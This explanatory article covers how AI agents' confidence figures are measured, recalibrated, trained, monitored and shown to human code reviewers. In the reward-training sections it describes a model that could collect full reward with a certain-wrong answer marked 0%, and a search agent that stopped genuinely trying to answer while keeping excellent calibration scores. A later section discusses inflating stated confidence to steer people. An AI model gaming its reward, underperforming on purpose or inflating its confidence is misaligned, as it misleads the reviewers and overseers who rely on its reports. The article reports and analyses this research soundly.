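Khan and Misri's lookup table had an ECE of exactly zero on the cases used to build it. Any lookup table would, because it replaces each figure with the share correct in those same cases. The corrected 200-change agent had an ECE of zero for the same reason, so that result doesn't show how well calibrated it will be on the next 200 changes.

A fair test therefore needs outcomes that were not used in the fitting. When outcomes are scarce, a company can split them into five parts, fit the correction on four, test it on the fifth and rotate until each part has served as the test. The threshold for accepting answers automatically also needs to be tested on separate outcomes. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes choosing this threshold on nine tenths of the answers and testing it on the remaining tenth. If no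 threshold reaches the target accuracy, that round counts as automating no answers.

Even a random split can make a correction look better than it is, because similar cases end up in both the fitting and test data. Khan and Misri's questions came from seven sets. When they fitted temperatures on six sets and tested on the seventh, average ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.073 in a random split. In two of the seven sets, the correction made ECE worse. For a coding agent, the closest equivalent is to fit on older changes and test on newer ones, since the company will use the correction on future work.

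### Why a rising correction leaves the ranking alone

AUROC depends only on the order of the figures. A correction that always gives a higher figure a higher corrected value, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope *a*, keeps that order, so it can't change AUROC.

Shen proves the equivalent result for thresholds. If a company can select a batch of outputs with a threshold on the corrected figures, it could have selected the same batch with a threshold on the original ones. Recalibration helps the company decide where to put the threshold, but doesn't let it make a better selection. The larger Gemma 3 12B, for example, answered 89% of the science questions correctly, and Platt scaling brought its ECE to 0.051. But its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence hardly helped to find the wrong answers.

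Martin-Maroto and colleagues point out that isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because its flat steps create ties. Ties also make the confidence figure coarser. In Shen's tests, with 200 questions for fitting, isotonic regression reduced the number of confidence levels from an average of 20 to about five, and to one in the worst cases.

A correction can improve the overall ranking if it treats different kinds of output differently. The corrected agent marked both documentation edits and database changes 70%, although 90% of the documentation edits and 50% of the database changes were correct. Correcting each kind separately would rank the documentation edits above the database changes. But this improvement comes from knowing the kind of change, which the company could have used without any confidence figure.

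Khan and Misri found that Laya needed opposite corrections for different groups of questions. It was overconfident by 22 points on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 5 on those with three to five, so applying a single temperature to all questions raised overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Khan and Misri then looked for a threshold that would let Laya answer alone with about 10% errors. With a single threshold, it could answer 6.9% of questions using the original figures and 46.3% after separate corrections for each group. With a separate threshold for each group, it could answer 45.4% using the original figures, so nearly all the gain came from separating the groups.

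### A predictor with more evidence

A separate predictor can use more than the stated confidence. For a coding agent, the inputs could include the type of task, the number of lines changed, which tests ran and passed, how many attempts failed along the way, and the stated confidence itself. Atlassian's filter for review comments is a predictor of this type, though its only input is the comment.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built one from the trace an agent leaves as it works. They recorded the probability of every token the agent generated and condensed the record into 48 numbers. Some describe how the probabilities change from step to step or vary within a step. Others describe the first and last steps, or the number and length of the steps. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, much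 like Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. A version that discards most of the inputs did best:

| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, predictor | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

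On the first two sets, the predictor improved both calibration and discrimination. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell by more than 90% but AUROC barely rose, so most of the improvement came from lowering the confidence figures.

Zhang and colleagues kept the predictor simple because agent runs are expensive to label. Trained on 100 to 400 labelled runs on factual questions, it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks trained on the same data. But it needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't expose. A company without them would have to rely on what it can observe from outside the model, such as test results.

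A predictor also can't account for information the company leaves out of it. Hullman and colleagues show that a reviewer who has relevant private knowledge can make a worse decision by trusting a calibrated probability over that knowledge. If the reviewer knows that a large customer depends on an undocumented billing rule, the right figure for a change to that rule may be far below the predictor's 90%.

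### Why a squared-error reward favours the true probability

The third route changes the model's own statements. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To improve confidence, the score has to depend on the figure c as well as on the outcome Y, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. One such reward is

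1 − (c − Y)²

This is 1 minus the Brier score for a single output, so the algebra is much the same as before. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p. A model that succeeds 70% of the time therefore earns 0.79 on average if it states 70%, 0.73 if it states 95% and 0.70 if it states 100%. The squaring is essential because without it the model would do best by exaggerating its confidence. If the reward were 1 minus the plain distance between c and Y, the model would earn 0.58 on average by stating 70% and 0.70 by stating 100%.

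But a model also chooses its answers, and this reward alone gives it an easy way out. It can write something certain to be wrong, state 0% and collect the full reward of 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by paying for correctness too:

Y − (c − Y)²

When the stated confidence c equals the true chance p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Some scoring rules lack this property. If the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome replaced the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer marked 0%, which would earn zero.

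Damani and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, gave 63.0% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as if the model had stated 100% confidence every time. The combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

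On mathematics, the combined reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate predictor, a second copy of the base model trained on recorded outcomes, reached the same ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On unfamiliar subjects, the model trained on the paragraph questions had a higher AUROC than its separate predictor (0.68 against 0.58), but its ECE was still 0.21, which is too high to take its confidence figures at face value.

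### When the reward makes the agent worse

Xuan and colleagues applied the same reward to agents that search for information, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, stopped making real attempts to answer. Its accuracy on a set of factual questions was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after ordinary training. Its confidence scores still looked excellent, with an ECE of 0.091 and an AUROC of 0.941, because such bad answers are easy for the model to identify and mark as bad.

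The formula p² helps to explain this. An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns only 0.04 on average, hardly more than the zero for giving up. Xuan and colleagues point to a related weakness, which is that a correct answer marked 0% earns the same as a wrong answer marked 0%. They changed the reward so that every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0:

- A correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²).
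- A wrong answer earns −β₂c².

If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the model still does best by stating the true probability. When both are 1, the model now earns an average of 0.24 for the answer with a 20% chance of being right, so trying is worthwhile. Unequal values would make the model overstate or understate its probabilities.

With this reward, accuracy was 45.5%, slightly higher than with ordinary training. ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303 and AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699, so the agent was much better calibrated than before but still badly overconfident. A version that solved mathematics problems by running code also improved, but its ECE stayed above 0.5 on two sets of hard competition problems. Xuan and colleagues compared their method with temperature scaling, but they fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show that training calibrates better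 than a proper recalibration would. The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence for training, because a correction that keeps the confidence scores in the same order could not have produced it.

Developers can also train confidence from examples instead of rewards. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the small model Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target confidence for each question was the share of its answers that were correct. The first attempt used only questions the model usually got right, so nearly every example taught it to state high confidence, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A company that trained only on merged changes would risk the same failure.

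A second attempt, which Cacioli had not planned, used all the questions and reached 0.774. But accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time, and those marked 95% were right 77% of the time. The model therefore still needs recalibration after training, which a two-row lookup table would provide.

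### Scoring each step against the final outcome

These experiments rate single answers, but an agent takes many steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state, after each action, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Many actions can be reasonable at a given step, so there is often no right answer to compare with. Hathidara therefore labelled every step with the final outcome and gave the agent a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated chance and Y is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Smaller terms rewarded using the right format and, in some versions, spreading the figures out.

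The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, working in three simulated environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In the first experiment, it learned from recordings of its own earlier attempts. The table compares the AUROC of its stated confidence with that of a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the output:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length alone | After training, with step number and length removed |
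|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, a formula that didn't use the agent's confidence predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence did, probably because failed attempts take more steps. In live ALFWorld runs, about 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an attempt that reaches a high step number is more likely to fail. A company should therefore try the formula first, although the last column shows that training also taught the agent something besides this pattern. After the same adjustment, the untrained agent's confidence was near chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53.

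The exact form of the reward had little effect on ranking. On WebShop, six different rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error. These included the plain-distance reward, which encourages exaggeration. This is expected because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Training with the task reward alone gave 0.56.

In a separate experiment, the agent learned from six live attempts at each ALFWorld task. Four versions of the reward reduced ECE across all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without lowering the success rate. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from the agent learning the base rate. The Brier scores support this. They fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but stating 5.7% confidence at every step would have scored 0.054.

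The first three steps are a better test because the step number barely predicts success there. AUROC over those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of those steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then separated two skills that AUROC mixes together: recognising which tasks will fail, and recognising which attempts at the same task will fail. In ALFWorld, training clearly improved the first skill but did not reliably improve the second, for which early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. In TextWorld, AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. A coding agent with the same strengths could help a manager decide which tickets to give it, but would be less help in choosing between two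 versions of one change. Each live result comes from a single training run, so the differences between the four rewards may be due to chance.

### What undoes a correction

Every correction assumes that new cases resemble the cases it was based on. A new version of the model, or a change in the software around it, can suddenly make that assumption false. Khan and Misri found that Laya's files already contained a correction for questions with eleven or more options. It made the probabilities more extreme, although their data showed that they should be less extreme. Average confidence in that group was 95%, but only 72% of the answers were right. None of the 30 retrained versions they examined contained a table of corrections by group.

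A change in the mix of tasks can also make the correction wrong, even if the agent stays the same. The corrected figure of 70% for documentation edits and database changes was right only because each kind made up half of the changes. If database changes grow to four fifths of the total, accuracy among changes given that figure falls to 58%. Shen's fitted temperatures show how much the right correction can depend on the task. For one model, a stated 90% should have been corrected to about 91% on the science questions but to 56% on questions designed around common misconceptions.

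Zhang and colleagues' predictor also transferred unevenly to new questions. After training on simple factual questions, it worked well on another set of factual questions, with an ECE of 0.070. On graduate-level science its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a predictor trained on that subject. When they trained it on multiple-choice exam questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031, but its AUROC was practically the same. It still ranked answers about as well, and only its confidence levels were wrong, which a lookup table or Platt scaling could correct.

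Sometimes the ranking gets worse too. *Pinocchio* (2026), which describes a predictor trained on answers from seven language models, reports that about 100 outcomes from an unfamiliar subject restored the predictor's calibration there, but not its lost discrimination. The ranking can also get worse when new users write differently. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested predictors trained on a model's internal activity on medical questions in textbook language. Their AUROC averaged 0.095 lower in three other writing styles. When the ranking gets worse, the company needs to add new evidence to the predictor, because refitting the curve won't be enough.

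### Monitoring and refitting

A workable routine follows from these failures:

1. Store each correction with the model version, prompt, tools, definition of "correct" and dates of the outcomes behind it. If any of the first four changes, the software should stop applying the correction.
2. Keep logging the original figure beside the corrected one, since a later refit has to start from the original.
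3. Watch every day for signs that need no outcomes, such as the agent suddenly writing 92% where it used to write 80%, or a jump in the share of database changes.
4. Audit a few random changes every week, and compare the average corrected figure with the share correct.
5. Before adopting a new model or prompt, run it on a sample of real tasks and have experts judge the results without seeing its confidence.
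6. Replace the old correction only if the new one has a better Brier score on outcomes that neither correction has used.

The audit in step 4 is slow. At 25 changes a week, a company has 100 outcomes after four weeks. If the corrected figures average 62%, the margin of error is still almost 10 points. A fall to 48% correct would exceed that margin, but a fall to 57% wouldn't. A company that treats any gap beyond the margin as an alarm should expect a false alarm about once in every 20 checks.

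After a real alarm, the next decision is how much old data to keep. Recent outcomes fit the present better, but there are fewer of them. With only a few dozen recent outcomes, moving all the figures up or down together, by changing b in the Platt formula, is safer than rebuilding a whole table. The other remedy is to collect outcomes from work that the first set left out, as Atlassian did when it retrained on comments from more projects.

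### When to withhold the figure

A company should show no confidence figure when it has no recorded outcomes for the current model and prompt, or for the kind of change in question. Software that acts on confidence needs the same default. Khan and Misri's program sends an answer to a person instead of accepting it automatically if the answer's group has no tested threshold.

The company should also remove the figure if it scores no better than the base rate on fresh outcomes. It can then state the base rate once, in the tool's documentation, instead of printing a different number beside every change.

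Letting reviewers skip changes above some confidence figure requires stronger evidence. Shen's method calculates the highest error rate that is plausible given the audited cases, and allows the threshold only if that rate is within the limit. A reviewer who can tolerate a 10% risk of a fault would need 29 audited changes above a threshold chosen in advance if all were correct, or 46 if one was faulty. At a 1% limit, the company would need 299 with no faults. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one raises these numbers.

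Shen's study used 200 questions for each of 22 combinations of model and task. Three combinations qualified at a limit of 20% errors, and none at 10%. The models were all small, and a stronger agent making routine changes might do better. But one of the three qualifying combinations got about 92% of its test questions right and still couldn't qualify at 10%, because 200 outcomes were too few to show with enough confidence that its error rate was below the limit.

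## Whether reviewers make better decisions with a calibrated figure

A calibrated figure improves decisions only if it can change them and people respond to it sensibly. Suppose the company has corrected its agent's confidence figures, and they match new outcomes. All three corrected figures are below the 90% threshold for skipping a check, so the reviewer still reads all 200 changes.

### When a calibrated figure can save work

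Suppose a better predictor could pick out a group of 60 from the 200 changes, and 95% of that group were correct. Leaving those 60 unread would let about three faults through, which would lose the company 15 hours. Reading the other 140 would take 70 hours. The total is 85 hours, 15 fewer than reading all 200 would take.

With a missed fault costing ten times as much as a check, the saving from skipping n changes of which a share p is correct is

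n × (10p − 9)

If only 92% of the 60 changes were correct, the saving would shrink to 12, and at 88%, skipping them would lose 12. An error of a few percentage points in the top group's figure can therefore cancel the benefit, even if the other figures are accurate.

The predictor would also need to discriminate better than the agent. Even if it only sorted the changes into these two groups, its AUROC would be 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the agent, and its resolution would be about five times as high. The company would also need evidence from audits. If an audit found three faults, it would have to cover 76 changes from the top group before the company could rule out a fault rate above 10%, by the calculation in the previous section.

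Finally, reviewers have to skip the changes. Those who read all 60 anyway save nothing, and those who skip half save 15.

### Rain forecasts and loans

Calibrating a figure doesn't by itself make people follow it more closely. Nizri and colleagues showed this with the rain and loan networks described earlier. In the rain experiment, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. Each saw 20 forecasts, rated how likely they were to cancel, and then learned whether it had rained. In the loan experiment, 175 people acted as loan officers. They read a borrower's details, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, and could change that rating after seeing the network's estimate. They also learned each outcome and earned small bonuses for good decisions.

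Different groups saw different versions of the figures, and people trusted the calibrated figures no more than the original ones. The correlation between the figures and people's decisions was also about the same for the calibrated figures, marginally higher for rain and slightly lower for loans.

One reason may be that the original figures were already fairly well calibrated. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1, far lower than that of the coding agents Kaddour and colleagues tested. Calibrating a coding agent's confidence figures would change them far more, so reviewers might respond more strongly.

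Nizri and colleagues got a clearer effect by adjusting the figures for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The standard formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, people perceive a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. A system therefore has to display about 91% for people to perceive 80%. The researchers adjusted the calibrated figures to approximately reverse this distortion. In both experiments, people's decisions then followed the figures significantly more closely than with calibration alone, although reported trust was no higher.

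The researchers did not compare the quality of decisions, so the closer correlation doesn't show that decisions improved. The adjustment also spreads the figures towards 0 and 100%, which alone can raise a correlation. Another group saw similar figures paired with random outcomes, and its correlation was lower. But that group had also seen the figures fail to predict the outcomes, so the comparison can't show how much the spread contributed.

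The adjustment would be risky in code review because it would have to show a calibrated 95% as about 99%. A reviewer who took that figure literally would expect one fault in 100 changes instead of five.

### Figures that conflict with the reviewer's own judgment

Reviewers often know things that the agent doesn't, and a calibrated figure can be hard to combine with that knowledge. Suppose an agent marks 100 changes 90% and another 100 changes 70%, and both figures are accurate. Before seeing the figure, the reviewer glances at each change and forms an impression:

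| Stated confidence | Reviewer's impression | Changes | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Sound | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| 90% | Doubtful | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 70% | Sound | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| 70% | Doubtful | 50 | 34 | 68% |

Among the doubtful changes, those marked 90% are more likely to be faulty than those marked 70%. This could happen if the agent gives high figures to changes that pass every test and the reviewer's doubts about those changes mostly concern billing rules that no test covers. A reviewer with time to read only one doubtful change would naturally pick one marked 70%, but would be more likely to find a fault in one marked 90%.

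In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person trusts an answer at least as much when the AI's confidence figure is higher and everything else is the same. They prove that in some situations nobody who follows this rule can make the best possible decisions, even when the AI's figures are perfectly calibrated.

The proposed remedy is a condition called human alignment. Applied to reviewing changes, it requires that if both the AI's figure and the person's own confidence are at least as high for one change as for another, the first change is at least as likely to be correct. If this always holds, a person who trusts higher figures more can decide as well as anyone could from the AI's figure and their own confidence. If the condition is violated only slightly, the decisions can only be slightly worse.

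One way to meet the condition is to calibrate the figures separately for each level of the reviewer's own confidence. In the example, the system would show 60% instead of 90% for a change that the reviewer found doubtful. This is a form of multicalibration, with changes grouped by the reviewer's impression, so it needs enough outcomes for every combination of figure and impression. It also requires the reviewer to record an impression before seeing the figure. If forming a useful impression takes half an hour of reading, the figure can't save the reviewer that time.

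Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the pattern in 15,063 existing judgments on four tasks. The table gives the largest violation of their condition in each task, followed by the AUROC of the AI alone, of people alone and of people after seeing the AI's figure:

| Task | Largest violation | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising cities | 0.013 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
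| Dating paintings | 0.058 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Estimating income | 0.298 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People with the AI did better than the AI alone only in the city task, which had the best alignment, and the margin was tiny. The other results don't follow the theory closely. They fell furthest behind the AI on paintings, where alignment was second best, and almost matched it on income, where alignment was worst. The tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

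Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran an experiment with 703 people, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's estimate and could change their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, people tended to see too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI estimated.

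When people's first guess was not the best one, they switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. Poor calibration can't explain the difference, because the least aligned group's AI had the lowest measured expected calibration error of the three. But the groups also saw different samples of cards, so they started with different information.

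A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison because its cards were chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's. The AI's figures for this group had been corrected for people's own confidence, using data from 302 other participants. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when their first guess had been the best one and weak otherwise. For a company, a gain of 2 points may not justify asking every reviewer for a confidence rating.

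### Exaggerating the figure on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, overstating its confidence might help them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), using the same four tasks. People answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence levels were roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

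The researchers first trained a program to predict how people respond to advice. They then used it to adjust the AI's stated confidence with a formula much like Platt scaling. They chose the formula's two parameters to make people's final answers as accurate as possible, rather than to make the figures match outcomes, and this produced exaggerated confidence.

Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), the university's own account of the study, reports that people's accuracy improved by about 2 to 6%, depending on the task. It explains that people tended to ignore advice given with 60 or 70% confidence, even when it was better than their own judgment. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities.

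Whether exaggerated confidence helps depends on how much better the advice is than the person. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%, so almost anything that made people follow it would help. In Li, Yang and colleagues' city experiment, the AI was only slightly better than people, and exaggerating its confidence reduced the gain from its advice. A reviewer who reads a change carefully should judge it much better than an agent whose changes are only 62% correct, so exaggerated figures would mainly persuade that reviewer to read less.

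The experiment also did not measure effects over time. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers, assumed that people's behaviour stayed the same and tested no experts. They wrote that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. With feedback, people would see more confident errors if the AI exaggerated its confidence, and such errors can lower trust for a long time. Nizri and colleagues' participants saw every outcome, and their trust in the adjusted figures did not change significantly, but they saw only 20 outcomes.

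Li and colleagues also object that someone could use adjusted confidence to steer people into decisions that harm them. A company that sells a coding agent benefits when customers accept the agent's changes, so it shouldn't decide how much exaggeration of the agent's confidence is good for them.

### Track records

A company could print the evidence beside the figure, for example "95%: 57 of the last 60 such changes were correct", so that reviewers can see how much data the figure is based on. Experiments with similar information have had mixed results.

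In Li and colleagues' second experiment, people who learned that their AI was calibrated and saw its record in practice gained only 0.6 points more from its advice than people without this help, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.72). In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet their accuracy after seeing its answers was 49.8%. Participants who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt an AI answer that conflicted with their own.

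People seem to learn more from watching an AI's record build up. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams of experienced trivia players chose AI teammates over several rounds, knowing nothing about them at first. Their choices came to reflect how well the AIs performed. When the two AIs on a team disagreed, the share of cases in which the team picked the correct one rose from 27% to 75%. The researchers recommend showing users, as they work, where the AI has succeeded and failed. A code review tool could show separate running totals for documentation edits and database changes.

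### Using the figure only to route work

Software could instead apply the threshold and send reviewers only the changes that need reading. Nobody would have to interpret a percentage, and the company would get the full saving from the 60-change example. But it would still need to audit a random sample of the skipped changes, in case the figures become unreliable. Reading six of the 60 would raise the total cost only from 170 to about 173, because the audit would also catch some faults.

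The trivia tournament offers indirect evidence for controlling when an AI may act. Teams could stop an AI teammate from answering on its own, and eight of the nine scored more points by doing so than if they had left it active. But they did it at the best moment only 9% of the time, and usually too late. They relied on what they had seen of the AI's performance, so the result doesn't show that routing by confidence works.

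### Bands and highlighting

A company can also replace percentages with a few labels, such as "read" and "can skip". Labels don't imply more precision than the data supports, and each can cover enough outcomes to be checked. But one label can't serve teams with different thresholds. A shop might skip changes that are 95% likely to be correct, while a bank would need to read them. Labels also need checking as much as percentages do, because Fregosi and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment showed that people respond strongly to "high" and "low" labels even when they are inaccurate. Li and colleagues tested only percentages and left labels to future research.

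A more specific signal shows the reviewer where to look. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers faulty code written by an older OpenAI model and up to ten minutes to repair each piece. Some code had no highlights. Some had highlights on the tokens to which the model had given a low probability, and some on the tokens that most earlier programmers had edited:

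| | No highlights | Low probability | Often edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlights based on the model's own probabilities didn't help. They often marked correct code, such as the name of a new function, because the model could have chosen another name. Programmers worked faster with highlights based on past edits than with those based on probabilities, and found them more useful. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

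The past edits came from people repairing exactly the same code, so this would be much harder for a real tool. In one task, the only highlighted character was a zero that had to be deleted. Removing it was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed in a rare case the tests didn't cover. When shown other designs, the programmers strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities.

### Stating what was not checked

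tianpan.co's *Confidence Strings, Not Scores* argues that even a perfectly calibrated number is the wrong thing to show. It describes a team whose coloured confidence badges had no effect on users, before or after recalibration, but the story has no source and reads as an illustration. The author would have the model name the doubtful part of its answer, the reason for the doubt and the quickest way to check it. For an address, the note might say that the unit number came from a noisy phone recording and that the user should compare it with the customer's record.

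*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. In its experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open the documents behind the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between two documents, and another read a justification of the verdict. In every group, people overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the stated certainty was high or low. In early trials without a time limit, people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI's output.

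Explaining the uncertainty had a limited effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that reports results for the same three kinds of display, found no significant differences between them in how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

A model's list of what it didn't check is also a self-report, and it may leave out the one thing that matters. For code, software can produce much of that list from records instead. It can show that no test covers repeat payments or that the agent never ran the billing tests. Reviewers can verify these statements, and a company can provide them before it has collected any data on outcomes.

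### Whether to drop the number

People who could use a confidence figure often base their decisions on something else. When the trivia teams revised an answer after seeing the AIs' suggestions, they cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of cases and their own knowledge in 35%, but confidence scores in only 2.2%. Decisions based on the scores were right 52% of the time. The scores came from 16 different AI agents with no common scale, so the teams were probably wise to ignore them. Their choices don't show what they would have done with calibrated scores.

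A number can also influence people who don't consider it useful. In the thesis, people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's stated certainty was high. An unchecked figure can therefore do harm even if reviewers say they ignore it.

The case for keeping the number rests on experiments in which people used it well. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Li and colleagues argue that hiding confidence loses the benefits of telling people about uncertainty. They found that a calibrated figure is better than one that is 10 points off, but they had no group without a figure, so they can't show that it is better than none. Nizri and colleagues cite a more direct test by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020). Showing confidence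 helped people judge when to trust the model, but it wasn't enough to improve the decisions they made together with the model. Those decisions also depended on whether people knew something that could make up for the model's errors.

For routine code review, a company has little reason to show a percentage beside every change. If the figure can identify changes that are safe to skip, software can apply a threshold more consistently than a busy reviewer can. The percentage could still be available on request to help a team with an unusual threshold or a reviewer who has time to read only 40 of 200 changes. A company that wants to keep it on display should first run the experiment described earlier, hiding it on a random half of changes and counting both the faults reviewers miss and the hours they spend.
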